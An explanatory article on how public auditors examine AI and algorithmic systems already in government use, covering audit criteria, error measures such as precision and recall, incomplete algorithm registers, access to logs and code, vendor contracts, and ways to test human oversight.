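# Government audits of AI systems in use

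## What a government audit of an AI system involves

In a government algorithmic audit, a public body, or someone acting for it, examines whether an AI or algorithmic system meets stated criteria. In 2025, for example, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada put six tax questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website, and Charlie answered two accurately. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly (*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025).

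The chatbot test takes up two paragraphs of an audit that is mostly about telephone lines, and the recommendation in that part of the audit is about human agents. Though small, the test has the essential features of a government audit of an AI system. Auditors who answer to Parliament, not to the tax agency, checked whether a system the public was already using gave accurate answers. A requirement like this, stated precisely enough to be tested with evidence, is called an audit criterion.

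A deployed system is one that an organisation already uses on real people or in real operations. Governments run many of them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites 3,611 uses of AI in the US federal inventory of April 2026, though such an inventory can include projects still in the pilot stage. Agencies class 445 of the listed uses as high-impact.

Deployment matters to an auditor because a system can do well in testing and badly in use. Developers test a model on data held back from training. After release it processes new data, and its accuracy can fall as circumstances change, which engineers call drift. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board under which auditors should "inspect a system in the actual implementation, processing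 activity, and running context". The system itself may also change around the time of an audit. Canada's tax agency replaced its chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version, closer to ChatGPT, in November 2025, weeks after the auditors reported, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025).

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", usually against standards set beforehand. Audits differ most in their independence. An organisation's own audit staff can usefully audit a system, often before release, when faults are easy to fix. But outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because the organisation rarely shares the results. External audits avoid that problem, but if they begin only after deployment, repairs take longer and some of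 the harm has already spread.

### Impact assessments and developers' own tests

An impact assessment is a forecast, made before an organisation uses a system, of whom the system could harm and how badly, along with what the organisation will do to lower the risk. Ontario's government uses two kinds: a privacy impact assessment, which covers the risks of collecting and disclosing personal information, and a threat risk assessment, which covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The European Union's conformity assessment is closer to an inspection. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, or in certain cases an outside organisation called a notified body, checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market.

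An auditor examines an AI system after it is in use, and can check whether anyone assessed its risks beforehand and whether that assessment was any good. Sometimes the assessment is missing. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical consultation into notes. Five of them had never submitted the required threat and privacy assessments, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

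A developer that tests its own system picks the questions, the test subjects and the pass mark, and it has a product to sell. Ontario is introducing a service that verifies people's identity from a live video of the face. The vendor supplied two test reports. The first covered 214 people, a group the vendor itself described as "too small". The second, on detecting faked faces, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The responsible ministry challenged neither report. Ontario's auditors concluded from the reports, without testing the software themselves, that the ministry had not met the province's requirement to choose systems tested on representative data.

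An organisation's own figures can differ greatly from an auditor's. Since 2019 the Canadian tax agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% for its human agents, but auditors who called with general questions about individual taxes got accurate answers 17% of the time. The choice of questions explains part of the gap. General enquiries make up only about a fifth of calls, and agents did far better on questions about the caller's own account, with 93% accuracy on individual taxes in a sample of recordings. Lax marking also seems to have contributed. In one case the agency's evaluator passed a call as accurate after assessing only one answer, although the others were wrong.

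According to *Unpublished*, the agency acknowledged that its own testers had at one period measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, and it put the generative successor at about 90% before release. The auditors got correct answers to two of their six questions. This casts doubt on the 70% figure but does not prove it false, because a chatbot that answers 70% of questions correctly will still get two or fewer right out of six about 7% of the time by chance. Six questions are also too few to produce a better estimate.

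### Who audits, and what they can order

Several kinds of public body audit AI systems, and their powers differ a great deal. The table shows the powers each usually has, though national laws vary, most of all for inspectorates.

| Body | Whom it can examine | What it can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Ministries, agencies and others that spend public money | Recommend changes and report to the legislature |
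| Inspectorate | Public services in its field, such as prisons or health care | Recommend; in some fields, order |
| Data protection authority | Almost any organisation that handles personal data | In the EU, order changes, ban the processing, impose fines |
| Consumer regulator | Companies that sell to the public | Order or sue to stop unfair or deceptive practices |
| Market surveillance authority | Makers, importers and sellers of regulated products, including AI systems under the EU AI Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall |
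| Public measurement laboratory | Mostly developers who submit a product for testing | Publish measurements |
| AI security institute | Mostly developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that people can put to many uses), by agreement | Report findings to the developer and the government |

National audit offices, formally called supreme audit institutions, are independent of the bodies they examine and report their results to the legislature, which uses them to hold the government to account. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) reports that in some countries, including Spain, France and Morocco, the office can also recover misused public funds. The power to recover money does not let the office switch off an algorithm.

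An audit office mostly depends on the auditee agreeing to its recommendations, or on a parliament making refusal awkward. In Ontario, the ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, while Supply Ontario accepted four of its five and part of the other. In the Australian state of Queensland, parliamentary rules require every Auditor-General's report to go to a committee. A report recommending that agencies assess the ethical risks of AI systems in use or under development went to committee on 16 October 2025, and the committee scheduled a public briefing with the audit office for 29 October (Queensland Parliament, 2025). Inspectorates often only give advice too. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2025) found faults in the probation service's risk scores and responded with recommendations and a request for six-monthly progress reports.

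Regulators (public authorities that enforce a law on companies or public bodies) can often compel cooperation, but only within the law that each enforces. A data protection authority can examine whether a hiring tool handles applicants' data lawfully, but not whether the tool was worth the price. An audit office routinely examines value for money when a ministry is the buyer, but it usually audits only the ministry, not the vendor. For example, Ontario's Auditor General told the ministry to validate vendors' test results, and addressed no recommendation to the vendor of the face-matching software. Auditing all of one system can therefore require two or three auditors.

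Laboratories and security institutes have technical skill but little authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, measures the error rates of face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, but a regulator or buyer has to decide what to do with the results. Audit offices tend to have authority but lack technical skill. Genaro-Moya and colleagues report that when the European Court of Auditors surveyed its counterparts in the EU, most named insufficient technical skills among the challenges AI would bring.

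### Three kinds of evidence

Most auditors begin by examining contracts, risk assessments, test reports, system logs, and the rules and checks that are supposed to prevent misuse. Ontario's audit relies largely on this kind of evidence. Data from the government's security software showed that 12,000 public servants had visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and the software rated 244 of those sites unsafe or unsecured. Training records showed that 3% of staff had taken the optional course on responsible use of AI.

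Auditors can also find old test results that nobody acted on. Supply Ontario had given every bidder for the AI scribe contract the same two simulated consultations. Medical professionals found errors in the notes from all 20 products that it later approved. For 12 of them, the notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, and a product could score zero on it and still be approved. The auditors learned this by reading the evaluators' comments and the scoring sheet, without doing any medical testing themselves.

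The second kind is the system's technical behaviour, which the auditor examines by sending inputs to the system and checking the outputs, as with Charlie, or by recalculating results from the code and data. This is the most direct way to learn what a system does, but many auditors lack the access and skills it requires. Brand and colleagues describe a scheme from the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, that ranks levels of assurance by what supports them. A review of documents gives the lowest level, and technical tests by a qualified auditor give the next. The highest level adds a reasoned argument that the organisation is managing the remaining risks.

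That scheme has no separate level for the third kind of evidence, outcomes for people, such as which claimants lost a payment, how often an identity check turned away older users, and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. The public cares about these outcomes, but they are hard to attribute to the system. A score is often one of several influences on an official's decision, and another agency may hold the record of what happened next. Ontario's auditors warned that some groups might face more rejections or delays from the face-matching service. They inferred this from the limited testing, because the service had not yet opened to the public and had no rejections to count.

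### The steps of an audit

Brand and colleagues describe a five-step procedure, modelled on financial audits, from earlier work by Lam and others: scope, documents, verification, report and certificate. A government audit usually begins before the first of these steps and continues after the last. Most of the examples below come from the Canadian contact-centre audit.

1. Find the system and get access to it, or to the people and records around it.
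2. Fix the question and the scope. The Canadian auditors asked whether the contact centres gave callers accurate information in a timely manner.
3. Set the criteria. The tax agency's management acknowledged that the auditors' criteria were suitable, which makes it harder to dispute the yardstick after a bad result.
4. Collect the documents and check them against the criteria.
5. Verify what the documents say, through interviews, data analysis and fresh tests. The auditors made 167 calls, and drew samples of 153 recorded calls and 51 of the agency's own quality evaluations.
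6. Put the findings to the auditee, who confirms the facts and responds to each recommendation.
7. Report, with a conclusion on the original question. The Canadian conclusion was that callers did not get accurate information in a timely manner. Where the audit tests compliance with a particular regulation, the auditor may also issue a certificate.
8. Follow up, by checking whether the auditee made the changes or, for a regulator with the power, by ordering them.

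Some public bodies want to repeat the testing steps throughout the year with oversight software, which monitors, tests or questions another AI system and reports to the people responsible for it.

### Four basic measures

When a system sorts people or cases, much of the technical evidence consists of counts of its correct and incorrect decisions. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrongful. Its system flags 150 claims for investigation, 60 of them correctly. It has therefore flagged 90 legitimate claims, missed 40 wrongful ones, and correctly left 810 unflagged. Engineers call a table of these four counts a confusion matrix.

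| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rightful claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the property the system predicts, here 100 of 1,000 people, or 10%. Recall is the share of people with the property whom the system flags, here 60 of the 100 people with wrongful claims, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags, here 90 of the 900 people with rightful claims, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the property, here 60 of 150, or 40%.

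The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and an agency can report whichever is more flattering. "Only 10% of honest claimants come under suspicion" and "60% of the people under suspicion are honest" describe the same 90 people. Overall accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because this system classifies 870 claims correctly, or 87%, while a system that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

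Precision also depends on the base rate, which the system's designers do not control. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of wrongful claims caught and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the figures above this gives 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. Suppose an office where only 1% of claims are wrongful uses the same system, with the same *r* and *f*. Among 1,000 claims, it catches 6 of the 10 wrongful ones and flags 99 of the 990 rightful ones. Precision drops to 6 in 105, just under 6%, and 94% of the flags are on honest people's claims, even though the software hasn't changed. An auditor who relies on a precision figure from another office, or from the vendor's test data, can therefore be badly wrong.

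Precision is the only one of these measures that an office can calculate from its investigations of flagged claims alone. If it never investigates the 850 claims that the system passed, it will not know that 40 of them are wrongful, so it cannot calculate the base rate or the share caught. The auditor has to ask for a random sample of unflagged claims, which should be fairly large because a sample of 100 would contain only about five wrongful claims.

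## Finding the systems and getting access to them

An auditor needs to know that software is flagging claims before asking for a sample of the unflagged ones. The natural place to look is an algorithm register, a usually public list of the algorithmic systems that an organisation or government uses. Registers save time, but they mostly contain what agencies chose to declare, and several governments' registers have omitted well-known systems.

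### What official lists leave out

The clearest measurement comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, which reports a 2024 survey of 70 government organisations. They named 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5% were in the national Algorithm Register. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a register might reasonably leave out the 167 that were experiments and the 141 others that the organisations had already abandoned. But even if all the registered systems were among the remaining 125 or so, the register would cover fewer than one in five of them.

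The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, yet they rated most of them "minimal risk". Many of those ratings are probably right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly help with internal work, such as turning speech into text. But an organisation can avoid extra requirements under the EU AI Act by rating its own system "minimal risk" instead of high-risk. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed to this incentive and called for some form of outside control. An audit sample therefore needs to include some systems that their owners rated "minimal risk".

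The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly deals with the same incentive among developers. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though people use it in a sensitive area such as hiring, but it must write down its reasons and register the system anyway.

In California, the results depended greatly on how the state asked agencies about their systems. A 2023 law requires the state to list its high-risk automated decision systems, which are those that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. For the first list, the technology department emailed instructions and a form to 204 agencies. None of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Yet CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department was giving most inmates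 a recidivism score, an estimate of how likely they are to reoffend. According to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, the department had used one of its tools, COMPAS, for at least a decade.

The next list, in June 2026, had six systems in use: three for prisoners and parolees, two for university students and one for unemployment claimants. One of the six, the California Static Risk Assessment, scores people from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 bars them from the state's community re-entry programmes. The legal definition seems clearly to cover this system, although someone had read it as excluding it.

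Johnson reports that the California Department of Technology attributed the longer list to closer questioning. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes how staff met agencies that had declared a system and asked whether its features were switched on, whom it affected, and whether officials acted on its output immediately or weighed it in a longer review. Six agencies then withdrew their entries. The report mentions no such meetings with agencies that had declared nothing, so the interviews were better suited to removing wrong entries than to finding missing ones. Agencies still decide whether a system meets the definition, and the law exempts the courts and the University of California.

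New York State had no inventory of its AI systems when the State Comptroller, who audits state agencies, examined four agencies for a report published in April 2025. Officials were unsure which of their tools counted as AI, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the state's AI rules, contrary to a determination by the state's technology office, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

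The state published its first inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any programs, 19 in all. The facial recognition software, in use since 2010, was still missing, although the same department had listed two other tools. The technology office warned that it had not validated the entries. Agencies could also ask the office to withhold a system for privacy or safety reasons. The number withheld is unknown, so readers cannot tell whether a missing system was withheld or overlooked.

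New York City agencies have had to report some of their algorithms every year since before 2023. The Comptroller's follow-up audit of August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, though a record number doesn't show that the list is complete. The auditors also found unclear reporting by agencies and continuing disagreement about what AI is, according to Smart Cities Dive.

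The US federal inventory has a better reputation. Agencies must judge whether each use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and the entries go through several stages of review. But *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

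A system's entry in a register can also contain very little information. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The register covers 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies, though some of the others may have nothing to report. Almost a quarter of the entries (24.4%) do not specify what data the system uses, and others give only a phrase such as "data from SharePoint", a file-sharing service. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure. Many describe error-prone work, such as classifying cases, without mentioning any risk or limitation. Das and colleagues studied the register and not the systems, so some departments may well train their staff without mentioning it, and an auditor would have to ask them.

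### Searching for unlisted systems

Auditors will probably learn more by asking what an agency's software does than by asking whether the agency uses AI. An official who sincerely denies using AI may still confirm that software ranks permit applications, flags cases for investigation or sorts child welfare reports by urgency. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gave Zou similar examples of routine uses that agencies could classify as AI or not under New York's rules.

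Purchase records are a good place to start, because agencies have to account for spending whether or not they think of a product as AI. Zou found in state contract records that the New York State Police use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service. The police do not appear in the inventory, although another agency had listed the same product. An auditor can repeat this check with little effort by searching every other agency's contracts for each product that one agency declares. Contract records miss free tools, features that a supplier adds to software the agency already owns, and anything built in-house, which accounts for 43.3% of the systems in the Canadian register.

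Budgets and grants can lead auditors to systems that the funding body does not run. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services funds local police technology through a grant programme that received another $75 million in July 2026. Grants from the programme have paid for licence plate readers that use AI. The division does not appear in the inventory and told Zou that it does not track how grant recipients use AI, so an auditor would have to trace the grants to the counties to find these systems. Auditors also need to check contractors. The state's children's services office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers but did not list it in the inventory.

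An audit office can survey many bodies at once. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% of the UK government bodies that responded had deployed AI, and another 37% were piloting or planning it. Bodies describe their own use of AI in a survey, as they do in a register, but the audit office can write the questions and check some of the answers. It should check the contracts of a few bodies that answered "none", which California's method did not do.

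Complaints can reveal a system through its effects, for example when many people lose a benefit on the same day. Johnson cites a case in California where fraud detection software paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. But people need somewhere to complain, and New York City has no formal process for public concerns about AI. Route Fifty reports that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to create one, but that by the time of the follow-up audit the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts. Complaints may also go to a different body from the one that uses the system. A Californian prisoner who disputes an automated risk score has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record, so the corrections department's files may hold few objections to the tool.

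Auditors can often find systems most quickly by asking the staff who handle cases, since they know which score appears on their screen and what happens when they ignore it. Computer records help auditors find tools that nobody bought or approved. In Ontario, auditors used security software to see which AI websites public servants had visited.

### How much access an audit needs

After finding a system, the auditor decides how much access to request. Deeper access lets the auditor answer more questions, but it also takes more skill to use and gives the company more grounds to object.

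**Documents.** Audit offices usually have a legal right to the records of the bodies they audit. Contracts, risk assessments, validation studies and minutes can show what an organisation knew, what it promised and whether anyone checked, but not how the system behaves. In California's inventory, the COMPAS entry has a heading for audits of accuracy, bias and discrimination. Under it, the corrections department states that it uses "several strategies" against errors and racial bias and describes how staff can override a score, but gives no error rate for any group. Elsewhere the entry mentions validation studies by independent researchers, which an auditor should request next. Companies often object that such documents are commercially confidential, but that is a stronger reason not to publish them than to withhold them from an auditor.

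With **query access**, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its code or internal workings. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a meaningful audit requires at least query access. Models trained on the same data or by the same method can behave quite differently, so only the finished model's outputs are firm evidence about that model. An auditor can submit two invented benefit claims that differ only in the claimant's age, or test situations that have not yet arisen. The auditor can reuse the same test on the next version or a competitor's product, and the company does not have to reveal its code.

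Query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, as Cen and Alur claim, only if the auditor reaches the version and settings in live use. A vendor could connect a test account to something else. EU product law offers a way round this by letting market surveillance authorities acquire products under a cover identity and examine them. Auditors also cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or what officials do with the output. Vendors may fear that heavy querying will let someone copy the model or learn how to get past a fraud detector. Confidentiality duties and a cap on the number of queries address most of these concerns.

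**Logs and outcome data.** Logs can show what the system did to real people, which version did it and whether an official overruled it. An auditor can combine them with later outcomes, such as the results of investigations and appeals, to calculate error rates in actual use. New York City's hiring-tool law generally requires auditors to use such records. These records cannot show what would have happened to people if the system had treated them differently, and they often lack details that a fairness test needs, such as ethnicity.

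Privacy is the main objection to giving auditors access, and it is a serious one because the records concern people who never agreed to be part of an audit. EU data protection law limits an authority to what is necessary and proportionate, which may mean working on pseudonymised records inside the agency's own computers. Some records may also be gone before the audit starts, because the AI Act only requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor who comes once a year may find half the year's logs deleted, and should ask the agency on the first day to preserve the rest.

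**Code and model internals.** This level covers the program, the training data and method, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Auditors can use this access to learn why a system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula earlier could at least have asked the company to justify it.

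An auditor who has the formula and input data for a simple risk score can recalculate every result. A large neural network's behaviour depends on its weights as well as its code, and the weights are very hard to interpret by reading them. Companies resist giving access to code and weights most strongly, since the training method may be their most valuable secret and leaked weights would let others run the model. California's consumer privacy law states that its risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. Under the AI Act, an authority can obtain source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system complies, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

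**On-site inspection.** An inspector who sits beside the officials using a system can see whether they read the explanation or just accept the score, whether they have invented workarounds, and whether the version in use matches the documented one. Registers and logs don't reliably record these things. A visit covers few cases, and people behave more carefully when watched, so it cannot establish how often a problem occurs. Companies may object that inspectors will disrupt the work or see other customers' data. If the software runs in a distant data centre, there may be little of technical interest at the local office.

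### Access powers in EU law

The main EU powers belong to different bodies and cover different systems. The table gives the AI Act's powers as adopted in 2024. The rows on the Digital Services Act apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Law | Who has the power | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Personal data and other information they need; entry to premises and equipment, under procedural law |
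| AI Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Providers' documents and their training, validation and test data for high-risk systems; source code as a last resort |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Documents on high-risk systems in listed areas; a technical test, on request, if the documents are not enough |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | European Commission and national coordinators | Data needed to check compliance; explanations of how the algorithms work and how the platform tested them |
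| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | Data for studying risks to society |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission | On-site inspections; access to databases and algorithms |

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. National audit offices get their access from national law, so they are not in the table. They may need a regulator's help to see a vendor's training data.

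Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may object that a researcher's request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of supplying the data. The same rule would suit most disputes over access, since a company can seldom show that no form of inspection is safe.

### Systems that a vendor holds

An auditor's right to see everything a ministry holds is of little use if the ministry has only a login to a vendor's system. External vendors built 38.1% of the systems in the Canadian register, and Microsoft alone supplied 46. For some of these, including software that detects prohibited items in airport screening, the entries barely specify the data or the users. Das and colleagues accept that some of the vagueness may be deliberate, for security, but they question whether even the operators can see the data.

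Courts have sometimes accepted this position. In Wisconsin, the defendant Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the tool's maker treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could keep considering the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limitations.

Public bodies often fail to ask for more when they buy AI systems. New York's corrections department uses a vendor's software to monitor prisoners' phone calls, and a mistaken flag can expose a prisoner to further investigation. The Comptroller's auditors found nothing in the contract about reducing bias, Government Technology reports. The state's Labor Department uses Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When a state senator asked the head of the technology office how his agency was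 managing such risks, he replied that the departments "are responsible for taking the risk". However, the vendors hold much of the evidence about those risks.

Publication rules help only a little, because a department can describe only what its supplier has told it. In November 2025, a government minister was asked what transparency conditions apply when UK departments buy AI. The minister's answer, *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), pointed first to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has been mandatory for all departments since February 2024 and sets out how public bodies should describe their algorithmic tools to the public.

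A better remedy is to write access into the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The failures above suggest what the clauses should require:

- The buyer, its audit office and any competent regulator may query the version in live use, through an ordinary account.
- The vendor keeps logs for longer than the interval between audits and supplies them in a usable format.
- The vendor announces changes to the model in advance and keeps the old version available for comparison.
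- The vendor hands over its test results, including the bad ones, broken down by the groups the system will affect.
- Named auditors may inspect code and training records under a duty of confidentiality, on the vendor's premises if necessary.
- The same duties bind subcontractors and continue for a period after the contract ends.

A small agency is unlikely to get Microsoft to accept such terms, so governments would do better to negotiate them centrally and to attach them to grants as well. It may not be possible to add the terms to existing contracts until renewal. Someone also has to use the rights. Ontario's ministry had two weak test reports from its face-matching vendor and challenged neither. If a vendor refuses access altogether, the auditor can still report that the public body has no evidence that its system meets the criterion, and ask why it is using the system on people.

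## Turning ethical principles into criteria that can be tested

An auditor who reports that a system fails a criterion must be able to say where the criterion came from. Laws and ethics guidelines mostly offer broad principles, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but the guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. In some, justice meant avoiding biased results, while others stressed a right to challenge a decision, so the same system could pass an audit under one interpretation and fail under the other.

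### From "human oversight" to a pass mark

The EU AI Act partly turns the principle of human oversight into testable criteria. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

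An auditor has to supply the details that an ethical principle leaves out. In the benefits office example from the first section, a system flags 150 of 1,000 claims, and 90 of those flags are mistaken. The table sets out one possible test for this system, assuming that an official reviews every flag before the office stops a payment. The pass marks are invented.

| Stage | Wording for the benefits office |
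|---|---|
| Principle | People should oversee the system |
| Criterion | Before the office stops a payment, an official reviews the flag and clears the claimant if the system was wrong |
| Indicator | The share of mistaken flags that officials clear, and the share of correct flags that they clear in error |
| Threshold | At least 80% of mistaken flags cleared, and at most 10% of correct flags |
| Evidence | A specialist's second look at a random sample of reviewed flags, plus a trial with planted errors |

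Reasonable people could dispute every row, partly because they may want oversight for different reasons. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, says in its guide to Article 14 that oversight should both prevent harm and keep people responsible for what a system does. These aims can conflict. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials, letting them overrule it may do more harm, but somebody who cares mainly about responsibility will still want an official to decide.

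The criterion is open to dispute because oversight comes in degrees. A person can take part in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide only when and whether to use it. According to AESIA's guide, taking part in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. An office that only reviewed monthly totals could therefore claim to have oversight too. The wording in the table rules this out because someone who wrongly loses a payment cannot wait for a monthly review.

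An office might prefer to report how often its officials overrule the system, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they think for themselves. An official who tossed a coin would overturn about half of all flags, clearing about 45 honest claimants and 30 people with wrongful claims. The table therefore uses two separate rates.

The threshold is the most obviously political choice. At 80%, officials pass if they clear 72 of the 90 mistaken flags, which leaves 18 honest claimants without a payment. A claimants' organisation may find that intolerable, while a finance ministry may worry more about the 10% limit on clearing wrongful claims. Tightening one requirement usually makes the other harder to meet, because officials who give people the benefit of the doubt will also clear more wrongful claims.

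Even the evidence can be disputed. The specialist who takes the second look may read the benefit rules differently from the official. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system produces deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. The office would have to make sure no planted mistake reached a real claimant, and staff who knew about the trial might check more carefully than usual. The trial also has to be large. If officials catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, so the result is weak evidence of whether they meet an 80% threshold. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74% to 85%.

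Auditors can test human oversight with a checklist or an experiment, and many will be tempted to use only a checklist because it is easier. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives sample checklist items: the overseer has had adequate training, somebody has warned the overseer about automation bias, and there is a stop button. An office could tick all three while its officials approved every flag without reading it. In the experiment the paper describes, overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers count how many faulty outputs they notice and correct. Experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a related field, and their results may not apply to another office. One compromise in the paper is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. An experiment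 seems worth the money from the start if the system can stop somebody's income.

### The Etzionis' proposal: ethics bots

Statistics cannot settle how many honest claimants may lose a payment so that the office can catch one more wrongful claim, because the answer depends on somebody's values. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni make an unusual proposal about whose values to use. They first divide a community's values into two kinds. Some, such as the bans on murder and theft, matter so much that the community enforces them by law. It leaves others to each person, such as whether to give to charity or donate an organ. AI systems must obey the law, and the Etzionis want other software to help check that they do. But a driverless car also faces choices that the law leaves open, such as whether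 to drive as fast as the law allows or save fuel, and whether, when it detects an accident, to wake a sleeping passenger or drive on.

The Etzionis object to asking the community what the car should do, because people belong to several communities with different values, and agreement tends to disappear as the questions get more specific. Many people want to protect the environment, for instance, but disagree about how much fuel a car may burn. Opinion polls don't solve the problem, because answers change with the wording and order of the questions, and people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again.

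Asking each user to choose a machine's moral settings shows more respect for individual choice, but the Etzionis consider it impractical. People already complained that Facebook's five main privacy settings were too complex. Faced with a long list of moral settings for every device, most users would give up or choose based on one or two features. The machine can't work out ethics by itself either, because it would need a starting philosophy, such as utilitarianism or Buddhism, and someone would have to choose it.

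The Etzionis therefore propose an "ethics bot", a program that analyses thousands of records of a person's behaviour, including data from their own computers, to infer their moral preferences and instruct their devices accordingly. If somebody buys recycled paper, drives a hybrid car and gives money to an environmental charity, the bot infers a concern for the environment and sets the car to use its air conditioning only in hot weather. The Etzionis trust behaviour more than statements, since a man who says he goes to church regularly may, according to his records, be on the golf course during services. The owner can override the bot at any time. The Etzionis cite the Nest thermostat, which observed a household for a week and then set the heating to suit it, as a simple bot that already works.

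People do many things they would not defend. The AI Safety Book's textbook chapter *Preferences* separates revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, from idealized preferences, which a person would hold with perfect information and judgement. A bot can observe only choices. Somebody who buys the cheapest clothes may not care about conditions in the factory, or may be unable to afford anything else. In one of the Etzionis' examples, a bot infers that its owner is self-interested and then shops for the best deal, even from sellers accused of using unsafe workplaces. If the inference is wrong, those purchases will still go into the record and seem to confirm it.

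The Etzionis have a partial answer. An owner who learns from the bot that he has given less to charity than he thought can tell it to give more, and a driver can tell it in advance to ignore commands he gives in a fit of road rage. Both features are sensible, but they let the owner's considered judgement overrule his behaviour, which weakens the case for inferring values from behaviour.

A related objection concerns robots whose ethics settings the user can adjust. An article on Robohub, a robotics website, warns that a user or a support engineer might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. A bot that learns from an aggressive driver could produce an aggressive car without anyone touching the settings, and the law would limit only its worst behavior. In later work, the Etzionis are also more modest about machine morality, arguing that there is little need to teach machines ethics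 because the kind of ethical choices that people have made for millennia can deal with much of the problem. They also call it a grievous error to build theories on extreme cases such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

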